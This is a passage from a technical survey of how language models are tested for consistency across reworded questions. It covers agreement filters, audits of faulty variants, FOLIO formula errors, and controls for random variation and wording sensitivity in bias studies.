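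A small study, *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026), tested seven open models on reworded versions of 19 science problems and found no consistent advantage for larger models. Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters gave stable responses 79.6% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the version with 235 billion. In the Hermes 4 family, the larger model was more stable, at 67.1% compared with 50.7%.

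De Zarzà and colleagues scored each response by how closely its text resembled a reference solution, and called the response stable if rewording the question changed the score by less than 0.05. Their figures therefore don't measure changes in correctness. A model could change its final number with little effect on the score, or keep the right number and score lower because it explained the answer differently. This makes the study weak evidence against the pattern that Faghih and colleagues found.

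### Restated theorems

Mathematical theorems are a more reliable source of test questions than facts, because a computer can prove that the original statement is true. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) took 50 theorems from Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics, and wrote them as plain English questions. GPT-4o then restated each theorem in up to eight ways. Some restatements reverse a comparison, so that "the square root of x is at least 0" becomes "0 is at most the square root of x". Others replace a term such as "prime" with its definition. Nine models had to answer TRUE or FALSE to each of the 366 resulting questions.

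| Model | Average accuracy | All-correct rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.4% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 82% |
| o4-mini | 96.4% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.0% | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.3% | 78% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 93.0% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.2% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 50% |

Accuracy differs by about 10 points between the top and bottom rows, and the all-correct rate differs by 32. The all-correct rate magnifies small differences in accuracy because it requires about seven right answers per theorem. If errors on different wordings were independent, a model with 96.4% accuracy would get all seven right for 77% of theorems, and a model with 86% accuracy would do so for 35%. The 32-point gap is therefore not enough to conclude that Claude Haiku 4.5 has a problem with rewording that its accuracy conceals.

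Thomas and Thomas tested this explanation by randomly shuffling each model's right and wrong answers across all the questions 10,000 times. Shuffling preserves a model's accuracy but removes any tendency for its errors to fall on the same theorem. With shuffled answers, the gap in the all-correct rate between the best and worst models was 40.3 points, larger than the real gap of 32. The differences in accuracy are therefore enough to produce the whole gap.

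The shuffling also showed that errors cluster by theorem, so a model that failed one wording was more likely than chance to fail another. The real all-correct rates were on average about 9 points higher than the shuffled ones, and the difference was statistically significant for six of the eight models in this analysis. This clustering could arise because some theorems are harder than others.

To compare the models on equal terms, Thomas and Thomas selected the 43 theorems that every model had answered correctly in the original wording. They also removed the restatements that their checks had flagged as faulty. DeepSeek V3 got at least one restatement wrong for 2 of the 43 theorems (4.7%), and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 18 (41.9%). These percentages are conditional hidden defect rates over several variants. In a larger edition with 84 such theorems, the rates were 9.5% and 41.7%. The sample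 was too small to rank most of the models in between.

This comparison removes only part of the multiplying effect, although Thomas and Thomas argue that it removes all of it. Every model now starts from the same theorems, so differences in which source questions they answered correctly no longer matter. But each model still has to get all of about six restatements right to avoid a failure on a theorem. The models' accuracy on all the wordings of the 43 theorems ranged from 87% to 97%, so the highest error rate per question was about four times the lowest, while the share of theorems with at least one failure differed by a factor of nine.

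Every theorem in the set is true, so a model could get a perfect score by always answering TRUE. Thomas and Thomas therefore wrote a false version of each theorem, for example by dropping a condition, and had these versions paraphrased too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected every wording of the false version for 86% of the theorems, and Haiku did so for 82%. They accepted every wording of the true version for 74% and 50%, respectively. Neither model was biased towards TRUE, and rewording made them reject true statements more often than it made them accept false ones.

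No model was best at every kind of restatement. Sonnet 4.6 failed 16.7% of the reversed comparisons, and GPT-4o failed none. When a definition replaced a term, GPT-4o failed 10.0% and Sonnet 6.0%. These differences come from very few questions, and on the larger set of 103 theorems Sonnet's failure rate for reversed comparisons was 8.3%. Still, the kinds of restatement a benchmark includes can affect which model looks most consistent.

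On 100 harder theorems, accuracy fell to between 38% and 81%, and answers varied more from one wording to the next. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini, varied least, though they had shown no such advantage on the easier theorems.

### Answers that are consistent and wrong

Instead of using an answer key, developers often ask a model the same question several times or in several ways and trust the answer if it stays the same. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how many errors pass this check. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions from each of four financial benchmarks. Three contain multiple-choice questions from professional exams: two levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) programme and the Chartered Market Technician (CMT) exam. The fourth, FinQA, asks for calculations from financial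 tables.

The team made up to ten types of variant for each question, with three variants of each type. Some types reworded the question or the wrong options, some reordered or relabelled the options, and others added irrelevant text or translated the question. A row in the results consists of one source question and its three variants of one type. For each row, Zhang and colleagues recorded whether the source answer was right and how well the answers agreed. Their agreement score for $n$ answers is

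$$1 - \frac{H}{\log n},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the answers. The score is 1 if all the answers are the same and 0 if they are all different. They called a row consistent if it scored at least 0.8. Their counts give the following table:

| | Source answer right | Source answer wrong | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 20,792 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 2,378 | 33.7% |
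| Total | 21,156 | 2,014 | 23,170 | 8.7% |

The error rate is almost six times as high in the inconsistent rows as in the consistent ones, so agreement is evidence of correctness. Keeping only the consistent rows cuts the error rate by a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%. But this filter still keeps 1,213 of the 2,014 wrong answers (60%), and it discards 1,577 right answers, about two for every wrong answer it removes.

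Those 1,577 rows are also hidden defects, and they make up 7.5% of the rows with a right source answer.

About 90% of all rows in this experiment were consistent, so most errors were bound to be consistent too, unless inconsistency was a very strong sign of error. As models become more stable, fewer errors will show up as disagreement, even if agreement remains an equally good sign of correctness.

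### How firm the 60% is

Zhang and colleagues report that the result barely depends on where they set the threshold, and take this as evidence that it is robust. For the multiple-choice questions, the scoring formula makes this almost inevitable. A row has four answers, and only five scores are possible:

| How the four answers split | Score |
|---|---|
| All the same | 1.00 |
| Three and one | 0.59 |
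| Two and two | 0.50 |
| Two, one and one | 0.25 |
| All different | 0.00 |

If one of the four answers differs from the rest, the score drops to 0.59. Every threshold from 0.6 to 1 therefore selects the same rows, those in which all four answers agree.

They also stress that in 77.7% of the consistent errors, the model gave an identical wrong answer to every variant. That is 942 of the 1,213 rows, which is exactly the number that came from the three multiple-choice benchmarks:

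| Benchmark | Wrong answers | Consistent and wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFA Level 1 | 515 | 248 | 48% |
| CFA Level 2 | 542 | 317 | 58% |
| CMT | 630 | 377 | 60% |
| FinQA | 327 | 271 | 83% |

Most likely, all the consistent multiple-choice errors had identical answers, as the formula requires, and none of the FinQA answers counted as identical. If so, the FinQA rows must have met a looser standard of agreement, perhaps because the models wrote their answers in free form. Without FinQA, 942 of 1,687 wrong answers (56%) were consistent. This figure is clearer than 60% and leads to much the same conclusion.

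The number of rows makes the results look more precise than they are. All 23,170 rows come from 800 questions, so each question appears about 29 times, with different variant types, tested models, and models writing and checking the variants. If a model gets a source question wrong, the error can recur in every row that contains that question. The 2,014 wrong rows correspond to roughly 140 cases of one model failing one question. With 140 independent errors, the margin of error around 60% would be about 8 percentage points either way.

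Variants that negate the question don't belong in the table, because negation makes a different answer right. Only 42 of the 1,213 consistent errors came from this type, so leaving them out would hardly change that number. The effect may be greater among the 19,579 rows counted as consistent and right. In some of those, the model could have answered the source question correctly and then wrongly repeated that answer on all three negated versions.

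Mistakes in the answer key would also look like consistent errors, because a model that gave the correct answer every time would be marked wrong every time. Zhang and colleagues chose professional exams partly because experts had validated the answers, which makes such mistakes less likely for three of the benchmarks.

### Asking a second model

Comparing two models can miss consistent errors, because both models may be wrong on the same items. Zhang and colleagues looked at 4,264 items that both models had answered and calculated that both would be wrong on about 45 if their errors were independent. Both were consistently wrong on 159. This comparison understates the overlap, since the 45 appears to cover shared errors of every kind, and there were 282 of those.

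Two models can share more errors than expected under independence without having learned the same mistakes, because the calculation treats all questions as equally difficult. If each model misses a random half of the hardest fifth of the questions and no others, each is wrong on 10% of all questions. The expected overlap under independence is 1% of all questions, but both models are wrong on 5%. To find out whether two models share specific misconceptions, a tester would have to check whether they choose the same wrong option more often than expected by chance on questions of similar difficulty.

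For someone who only wants to catch errors, the cause matters less than whether the two models give the same wrong answer, because comparing them misses only those errors. When their wrong answers differ, the disagreement shows that there is an error. Both models were wrong on 282 items, so a comparison would miss errors on at most 282 items.

### What agreement can replace

Testers can use disagreement between equivalent questions to prove that errors exist and to set a minimum on their number, even without knowing any right answers. Disagreement also helps them decide what to check first. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the inconsistent rows made up a tenth of the total and contained 40% of the errors. About one in three of those rows had a wrong source answer, compared with one in 17 of the others. Cho and colleagues suggest using metamorphic tests in this way, to choose which inputs are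 worth labeling by hand.

Ranking models by their agreement across rewordings can be misleading. On SimpleQA, Faghih and colleagues found conflicting grades on 4.2% of questions for Llama 3.1 8B and 29.7% for GPT-4.1. Llama was more consistent because it declined to answer 96% of the original questions. It got 0.9% of them right, compared with 38.3% for GPT-4.1.

A tester also can't tell from agreement how many accepted answers are wrong. If all 1,213 consistent errors in Zhang and colleagues' experiment had been consistent right answers, every agreement score would have been the same, but the error rate among accepted answers would have been zero instead of 5.8%. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs the right answers to at least some of the questions. Zhang and colleagues recommend labelling a small sample before relying on an agreement filter in a new field. At an error rate of 5.8%,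 a random sample of 200 accepted answers to different questions would contain about 12 errors on average, and a tester could use it to estimate the rate to within about 3 percentage points.

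## Audits of whether the variants are really equivalent

A violation counts against a model only if the variant has the same right answer as the source question. In an example from Cho and colleagues, a program that adds spelling mistakes turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?". A model that answers only the first question has broken the metamorphic relation, but many people would also answer only the first.

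The *false report rate* is the share of reported violations that are not the model's fault, because the variant is faulty or because software misread the model's output. Testers estimate it by reading a sample of the violations. If $V$ is the reported violation rate and $F$ the false report rate, the share of test groups with a real violation is

$$V(1-F).$$

A reported rate of 24% with a false report rate of 25% therefore leaves 18%.

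Faulty variants can also hide defects. Suppose a rewording accidentally changes the right answer from True to Unknown, and the model answers True both times. The answers match, so the tester sees no violation, but the model got the variant wrong. Here is an invented test of 1,000 groups, 100 of them with faulty variants:

| | Sound variant | Faulty variant |
|---|---|---|
| Answers differ | 180 | 60 |
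| Answers match | 720 | 40 |

The tester sees 240 violations, of which 60 are false reports. Removing those leaves 180, which is 18% of all groups and 20% of the 900 with sound variants. In the 40 groups at the bottom right, the two questions have different right answers but the model gave the same answer to both, so at least one answer was wrong. The test records all 40 as agreement, so an auditor has to read some of the matching pairs as well as the violations to find out how common such groups are.

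The false report rate also depends on the model. A perfect model would change its answer on all 100 faulty variants and on no others, so its violation rate would be 10% and its false report rate 100%. A low false report rate on weaker models therefore does not show that the variants are good enough for testing stronger ones.

### Two audits with very different results

Cho and colleagues sampled three violations at random for each combination of model, task and relation, but they give the total as 937 in one place and 967 in another. Three of the researchers divided the sample among themselves and judged 62% of the violations to be real, a false report rate of 38%. Correcting the overall violation rate of 18% for false reports lowers it to about 11%.

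That 11% is only a rough estimate because the sample gave every combination equal weight, so a relation that produced thousands of violations counted no more than one that produced a few dozen. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026), in *LLMORPH*, a description of their testing software, add that the false report rate ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. At those extremes, a violation rate of 20% could mean 20% real violations or only 6%, so a relation with a high violation rate is not necessarily good at finding faults.

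Faulty inputs were the most common cause of false reports. Some edits accidentally changed the meaning, and others failed to change it as intended. The same kind of edit can be sound for one task and faulty for another. Asking for the "highest" building instead of the "tallest" does not change the answer, but a program that rates how positive a review is may be right to score "superb" higher than "great".

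Most of the other false reports came from comparing free-text answers. In the question-answering task, 31% of the false reports arose because the software treated "unknown" and a similar response as different answers. In the relation-naming task, 24% arose because a pair had more than one right answer. Comparing answers caused no false reports when the models chose from three fixed labels.

Repeating the test does not filter out violations caused by faulty inputs. Cho and colleagues ran every failing group nine more times. Of the violations they had judged real, 21% appeared in all ten runs, compared with 46% of those caused by a faulty input. The faulty edit is present in every run, so a tester who keeps only the most repeatable violations will keep a larger share of the false ones than of the real ones.

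A false report rate of 38% is not unusual for tests of this kind. Cho and colleagues collected the rates from 15 earlier studies of language software and found a range of 0% to 57%.

Zhou and colleagues report that only 1.38% of the violations they sampled from their logic-based variants were false reports. They drew 360 violations at random from the 4,613 produced by the six models they tested. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then checked whether each variant faithfully expressed the formula behind it, and flagged 54 as possibly faulty. The researchers read those 54 by hand and confirmed that four were faulty. They also found one case in which the software had misread a model's output, for five false reports in total.

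With five false reports among 360 violations, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 0.5% to 3% for the false-report rate. The larger uncertainty is about the 306 violations that GPT-5.4 did not flag, which the researchers accepted as real without checking them by hand. The hand check showed that only four of GPT-5.4's 54 flags were correct, but it did not measure how many faulty variants GPT-5.4 missed. If 3% of the unflagged cases were faulty, there would be about nine more false reports and the overall rate would be close to 4%; if 10% were faulty, the rate would be about 10%. If the researchers had read a random 60 of the 306 and found no faults, they could have concluded with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the 306 were faulty.

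Part of the gap between 38% and 1.38% comes from the tasks. Zhou and colleagues used three fixed labels throughout, so they avoided the problems of comparing free text. The two teams also applied different standards. Cho and colleagues read the source question, the variant and both answers, and judged whether the model had made a mistake. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare each variant with its formula, so their check could not detect a formula that did not match the source question.

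### A correct answer counted as a failure

One of the failures that Zhou and colleagues print in full has this problem. They chose it to show how renaming properties causes a model to make errors. The source question is about a program that summarises texts. The table gives shortened versions of its premises next to the formulas that the variant expresses in words. In the formulas, $m$ is the summariser, $d$ is labelled data, and $Pre5(m,x)$ replaces "$m$ is trained with $x$".

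| | Source question | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine learning algorithms are supervised, unsupervised or reinforcement learning | $\forall x\,(Pre1(x) \to Pre4(x) \lor Pre6(x) \lor Pre2(x))$ |
| 2 | Unsupervised learning needs no labelled data | $\forall x\,(Pre6(x) \to \neg Pre3(x,d))$ |
| 3 | Machine learning algorithms train the summariser | $\forall x\,(Pre5(m,x) \to Pre1(x))$ |
| 4 | Reinforcement learning does not train it | $\forall x\,(Pre2(x) \to \neg Pre5(m,x))$ |
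| 5 | The algorithm that trains it needs labelled data | $\forall x\,(Pre1(x) \land Pre5(m,x) \to Pre3(x,d))$ |
| Conclusion | Supervised learning trains it | $\exists x\,(Pre4(x) \land Pre5(m,x))$ |

The answer to the source question is True, by elimination. The algorithm that trains the summariser needs labelled data, so it is not unsupervised, and premise 4 rules out reinforcement learning. Only supervised learning is left. The model answered True to this question and Unknown to the variant, which the test counted as a violation.

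But Unknown is the right answer to the variant. All five premises are universal statements of the form "for all $x$, if ... then ...", and there is no premise that anything trains the summariser. In a situation where nothing has property $Pre1$ or $Pre6$ and the summariser bears relation $Pre5$ to nothing, premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 are true because nothing meets their conditions, and premise 4 is true because nothing trains the summariser. The conclusion that some $x$ trains the summariser is false in this situation, so the premises do not entail it.

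The premises also do not entail that the conclusion is false. If the summariser's only training algorithm has properties $Pre1$ and $Pre4$ but not $Pre2$ or $Pre6$, and needs labelled data, the premises and the conclusion are all true. The model's explanation for its answer, that the premises did not guarantee the existence of such an $x$, is correct.

The missing premise is

$$\exists x\,Pre5(m,x),$$

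With "something trains the summariser" added as a premise, the elimination works again and the answer is True. In English, the third premise of the source question already implies this, because a program trained with machine learning algorithms must have been trained with at least one. But the formula means only that *if* anything trains the summariser, it is a machine learning algorithm.

Renaming leaves the logical form of a question unchanged, so it did not cause this fault, and the original formulas must have lacked the same premise. The audit compared the variant only with the rewritten formula, so this failure could be mistaken for a real violation. It also counts as a hidden defect, because the model had answered the source question correctly.

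### How often FOLIO's formulas are wrong

FOLIO is one of the three benchmarks that supplied the source questions for these variants, and other researchers had found errors in its formulas. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) tested a system in which a language model translates questions into logic and a theorem prover works out the answers. The researchers found 22 of FOLIO's 204 validation questions unusable. Four had unbalanced parentheses, ten had a different number of formulas than premises, and eight had formulas that led to a different answer from the benchmark's label.

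Brunello and colleagues found more errors because they also checked whether each formula matched the meaning of the English. They reviewed 275 entries, made up of 73 whole sets of premises and 202 single conclusions, and found wrong formulas in 117. Of these, 29 had syntax errors, such as unbalanced parentheses or misspelled symbols. The other 88 were well formed but did not match the English, for example because they left out information or applied "for all" to the wrong part of a sentence. The two reviewers checked each other's work and at first disagreed in 9.1% of cases about whether a formula was correct.

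The 42.5% error rate applies to entries, not sentences. A set of premises has about six sentences and counts as wrong if any sentence is wrong. If each wrong entry has only one wrong sentence, about 18% of the sentences are wrong.

A small inconsistency in a formula can break an argument. One FOLIO entry uses the symbol "highSchoolDance" in one formula and "highSchoolDances" in another. Someone reading the English would connect the two premises, since both are about people who chaperone high school dances, but in the formulas the two names are unrelated. If a program replaced one of them with an arbitrary code, the connection would disappear from the variant's English as well. Zhou and colleagues removed FOLIO questions whose formulas software could not read, but software can still read a formula with a misspelled name.

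Ambiguous English causes a different problem. Brunello and colleagues marked 49 entries as having more than one defensible reading. For example, "Peter's pets are all either monkeys or birds" may or may not allow a pet to be both, and "some pets" may mean at least one or at least two. A formula can express only one reading, and a variant made from it may state that reading explicitly. A model that read the source question the other way could then change its answer without making a mistake. Their list also includes the first premise of the summariser question, which does not say whether the three kinds of learning can overlap, but the answer is the same either way.

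Many wrong formulas still lead to the right label, so the solver that Brunello and colleagues used disagreed with only 18% of FOLIO's labels. If 18% of renamed questions also had a different right answer from their source questions, a model that answered every question correctly would have a violation rate of 18% on renamed questions, more than half of the 33% that Zhou and colleagues measured. The real figure is probably smaller, because some of the solver's disagreements came from wrong labels rather than wrong formulas. Brunello and colleagues corrected 17 labels, or 8.4% of the conclusions. But even if only 5% of renamed questions had a different right answer and models noticed each time, about 15% of the violations for renaming would be false reports, ten times the rate in the audit.

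### Filters that compare two texts

Testers can reject many faulty variants before the test. A common method is to ask a model trained to judge entailment whether the source text and the variant entail each other. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, give a variant $x'$ of a text $x$ the score

$$\min\big(P(x \text{ entails } x'),\ P(x' \text{ entails } x)\big)$$

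and accept it only if the score is above a threshold. Checking one direction is not enough, because "My car has four wheels" entails "My vehicle has four wheels", but not the other way round.

A variant can also keep its meaning but be worded so clumsily that a model fails because of the wording. Chen and Besenk therefore use a language model to measure how predictable each text is, and reject variants that are much less predictable than the original.

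They report that human annotators mostly agreed that the accepted variants had kept their labels. But the labels were broad categories, such as whether a film review is positive or a software report describes a bug, so a variant could keep its label without being equivalent. Among their examples, changing "boring" to "plain" in a review scores 0.81, and adding "despite being a disaster to some" to a sentence that calls a film a masterpiece scores 0.78. Both edits change the meaning, and the answer to a logic question could depend on such a change.

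Faulty paraphrases probably also got past the two-way entailment filter that Faghih and colleagues used on grade-school problems. An entailment model can make errors on the same negations and conditions that the test covers.

### Human readers

People can catch errors that these filters miss, but only if they check the logic and not just the style. Thomas and Thomas looked at how eight benchmarks verify their paraphrases and found that none tested for logical equivalence. One of them, the mathematics benchmark MathCheck, checked only for fluency.

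This can miss errors, as their own first dataset shows. GPT-4o had reworded the logical connectives in theorems, for instance by replacing "if and only if" with "exactly when". They audited 15 of these rewordings and found that 47% were wrong. Some errors of this sort turn "if" into "if and only if", which can make a true theorem false. A model that correctly answers FALSE to such a variant is marked wrong because the answer key still lists TRUE.

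Reading every entry is slow, so Brunello and colleagues tested whether a language model could pick out the ones people should read first. They used Google's Gemma 4 to check each formula in FOLIO, and a simulated reviewer started with those it marked as doubtful or wrong. The reviewer read about 20% of the entries to raise the share of correct formulas to 90%, whereas reading in random order required 76% of the entries. Gemma marked about half of the entries as correct, and more than 97% of those were.

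Zhou and colleagues similarly had a model screen first and people read what it flagged. Unlike them, Brunello and colleagues already had human judgements for every entry, so they could measure how many errors the model had missed. They advise anyone using the method on new data or with a new model to check this again on a small sample.

### Theorem provers

A prover can test whether a benchmark's labels follow from its formulas by checking whether the premises are consistent with the conclusion and with its negation. If they are consistent only with the conclusion, the label should be True. If they are consistent only with the negation, it should be False, and if they are consistent with both, it should be Unknown. If they are consistent with neither, the premises contradict one another. This check would give Unknown for the original formulas of the summariser question, which the answer key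 labels True, so the tester could have dropped the question before making any variants.

Ni, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents*, ran such a check on FOLIO with the prover Vampire. The formulas gave the expected label for 154 of 203 validation questions and 674 of 1,001 training questions. Two language-model agents then tried to repair the rest. One looked for errors in the translation, and the other corrected them. They fixed 10 validation questions and 23 training questions, and left 39 validation questions and 304 training questions for people to review.

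The agents repeated their repairs until the prover returned the expected label, which is a weakness of the method. If that label is wrong, a successful repair makes the formulas wrong too. Even without repairs, a wrong formula passes the check if it happens to give the right label. This is most likely when the right answer is Unknown, because a formula with a missing piece usually leaves the conclusion undecided too, so the prover returns the same label with or without the piece.

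Olausson and colleagues propose translating each formula back into English and comparing the result with the original sentence. They suggest this to improve a model's translations into logic, but it would also provide the direct comparison of meanings missing from the audit of the logic-based variants. A reader who saw "if anything trains the summariser, it is a machine learning algorithm" next to the original premise could notice that the formula does not imply that anything trains it.

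### Variants that most models fail

Thomas and Thomas use the tested models to find faulty variants. They flag a variant if at least six out of nine models, or three out of four in a smaller group, get it wrong after answering the source question correctly. If several good models all get the same rewording wrong, the rewording may be at fault.

The method found four faulty paraphrases (3.1%) in 129 groups of questions from MathCheck, for less than $10. Removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth, behind Claude Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Removing so few questions changed the order only because the models' scores were close, but differences this small often decide benchmark rankings.

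A flag is a reason to read the variant but not to delete it, because models also share real weaknesses. A sound variant that most models fail is among the most useful in the test. Deleting every flagged variant unread would lower the violation rate by removing the hardest cases.

The method also misses any faulty variant on which most models keep their old answer. Those are the variants that hide defects, and the method is most likely to miss them when the models tend to repeat their earlier answers. To find them, someone has to read a sample of the pairs on which the models' answers agree.

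## Controls for random variation and general sensitivity to wording

Models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt, so a model can violate a metamorphic relation even when the variant is sound. Some test groups would contain two different answers even if every variant were an exact copy of its source question. The tester needs to know how many such groups there would be before attributing a violation rate to the rewording.

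### How often two identical runs disagree

Suppose a model gives answer $i$ to a question with probability $p_i$, and separate runs are independent. Both runs give answer $i$ with probability $p_i^2$, so the chance that they agree on some answer is the sum of these squares. The chance that they disagree is

$$1 - \sum_i p_i^2.$$

If a model answers a question one way with probability 0.9 and another way with probability 0.1, two runs will both give the common answer 81% of the time, both give the rare one 1% of the time, and disagree the other 18%. With only two possible answers, the disagreement rate is simply $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1$, which *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) identifies as the Gini–Simpson index, a measure of how mixed a set of outcomes is. For such a question, a violation rate of 18% would be no evidence that the variants had any effect.

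Chance variation also produces hidden defects. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, and we test it on that question and an identical copy. It gets the source question right and the copy wrong 9% of the time, and the reverse happens equally often. The hidden defect rate is therefore 9%, and the conditional rate, which counts only cases where the source answer is right, is 10%. Chance alone produces equal gains and losses on average, so a clear excess of losses points to another cause.

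Accuracy does not determine the disagreement rate. A model that always gets the same 90 questions right and the same 10 wrong has an accuracy of 90%, like the model above, but has a disagreement rate of zero. The tester therefore has to repeat each prompt, calculate the disagreement rate for each question and average the results.

Like Faghih and colleagues' measure of pairwise disagreement, the formula also compares each run with itself, so it gives too low a figure when there are few repeats. *LLMs are One-Shot URL Classifiers and Explainers* (2024) applied it to five runs per web address. A four-to-one split therefore scored $1 - 0.8^2 - 0.2^2 = 32\%$, although four of the ten pairs of different runs (40%) disagree.

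### Temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

In theory, repeated runs at temperature 0 should match, and Zhou and colleagues relied on this setting for every model except the reasoning models. Lowering the temperature does make runs more consistent. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured whether Llama 3.1 8B consistently refused requests by comparing single runs with the overall result of five. Single runs agreed with the overall result 90.3% of the time at temperature 1, 92.8% at 0.7 and 98.7% at 0.

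For longer procedures, the setting may make little difference. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each configuration 30 times, covering 12 models and 10 reasoning strategies (procedures for prompting a model, often many times per problem). On a set of questions that require combining several facts, the top model outscored its nearest rival in 88% of paired runs, and the top strategy did so in only 77%. A researcher who ran each strategy once would therefore have failed to put the better one ahead 23% of the time.

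They then tested three of the strategies on three tasks with GPT-4.1 Nano at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. Scores didn't vary in two of the nine pairs of strategy and task. In the other seven, they varied about as much at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and sometimes more. All three strategies use several steps, so a small early difference can grow, and some strategies also make random choices of their own. This makes the result weaker evidence about variation in a single short answer.

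Potatmitis and colleagues attribute only 1.2% of the variation in scores on individual items to repetition when they compare strategies, and 0.6% when they compare models. The repeat effect covers only runs in which scores rose or fell together, so these low figures do not show that answers rarely changed. About a quarter of the variation remained unexplained, and that quarter would include any answer that changed between runs while others stayed the same.

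Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, asked models to rate the urgency of emergency patients on a five-level scale, using single answers at temperature 0. They gave 500 cases to Google's Gemini 3 Flash twice, and its ratings differed in 2 of 499 valid pairs (0.4%, 95% confidence interval 0.05% to 1.4%). In their main experiment, the two versions of each case differed in the patient's name and gender, and Gemini changed its rating in 11.7% of 9,346 pairs. The repeats ran on a different hosting service, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance variation.

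They did not repeat the test on their other four models, but another part of their experiment was nearly equivalent. To test a possible remedy for bias, they removed the name, age and gender from both versions of each case. If this removed every trace of those details, the two versions became identical, and any difference between their ratings was due to chance.

| Model | Ratings changed: name and gender differ | Ratings changed: name, age and gender removed |
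|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% |

Young and Matthews assumed that chance would change at most 5% of ratings, and concluded that all five models were sensitive to gender. But chance variation could account for the whole rate for the last three models in the table. Removing the age may have made some cases harder to rate, so the right-hand column is only an estimate of how much the ratings would have varied on the full cases.

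DeepSeek's ratings nevertheless show evidence of a gender effect. When the name and gender differed, DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent than the man in about 68% of the changes. When the name and gender were removed, the changes split evenly between the two directions. Chance variation would not favour one direction, so there may be bias even when the change rate is no higher than the repeat rate.

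Newer models also differ in how repeatable their answers are, so one model's repeat rate is a poor guide to another's. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) compared ten runs at temperature 0.2 using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97 on both surveys, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one and 0.77 on the other.

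### A paraphrase of the same size as the control

A model that gives the same answer every time can still be close to undecided. If it assigns True a probability of 51% and False 49%, it always answers True at temperature 0, so repeating the prompt doesn't show how close the probabilities are. But any edit that lowers the probability of True by two points changes the answer, whatever the edit is about.

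Controls for sensitivity to wording matter when researchers change one feature of a prompt and attribute the changed answers to that feature. Changing "he" to "she" changes a patient's gender, but it also changes the wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should compare the edit with a paraphrase that leaves the feature alone.

One study used 919 multiple-choice diagnosis questions from the medical benchmark MedQA, excluding cases where gender was medically relevant. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and paraphrasing one sentence instead changed 14.1%. Most of the changes after the gender swap could therefore have come from general sensitivity to wording, so the 14.9% can't be read as a rate of gender bias. A 70-billion-parameter version changed fewer answers, 7.4%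 after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, and the difference between those two rates was statistically significant.

A control paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit it is compared with. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 60% of the text instead of 5%, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer about whether patients could manage at home in 14% of cases instead of 6%. They therefore measured the share of tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes) that each edit changed, and asked GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that changed the same share to within half a percentage point. For example, to match a gender swap that changed one of 58 tokens, GPT-5.2 replaced "somewhat" with "fairly" in the description of an ache. If 50 attempts produced no match, they used the closest paraphrase that did not change a larger share than the edit.

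### Testing the gap

Some questions are much easier to disturb than others, so Yang and colleagues compare the edit and the paraphrase on the same question. Let $x_i$ be the original prompt, $x_i'$ the edited prompt and $x_i''$ the paraphrase, and let $d$ measure how far the model's answer probabilities move. For each question they calculate

$$\Delta_i = d(x_i, x_i') - d(x_i, x_i'').$$

A *paired t-test* divides the average of these differences by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by $\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ questions. A large positive result means the edit moved the probabilities further than the paraphrase did, by more than chance would explain. Because the test compares the two changes on the same question, a question that is sensitive to both adds little noise.

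The *flip rate*, the share of answers that change, is one number for the whole set, so they tested it with a *bootstrap*. For MedQA, they drew 919 questions at random from the original 919, allowing repeats, and calculated the gap between the flip rates for gender swaps and paraphrases. They did this 10,000 times, keeping each question's gender swap and paraphrase together. The p-value is the share of draws in which the gap was zero or negative, which was 0.272 for the smaller model and 0.038 for the larger one.

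The smaller model's result does not rule out an effect of gender. Its gap was 0.8 percentage points, and a p-value of 0.272 implies a margin of error of 2 to 3 points, so an effect as large as the larger model's 1.4-point gap would fit the data.

### Why probabilities reveal more than changed answers

A flip rate counts a shift in probability only if it changes the model's answer. A drop in the probability of "yes" from 0.55 to 0.45 changes the most probable answer, but a drop of the same size from 0.95 to 0.85 does not.

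Yang and colleagues therefore also measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities. One of their measures is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. If $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities before and after the edit and $M$ is their average, it is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \log_2\frac{Q_k}{M_k}.$$

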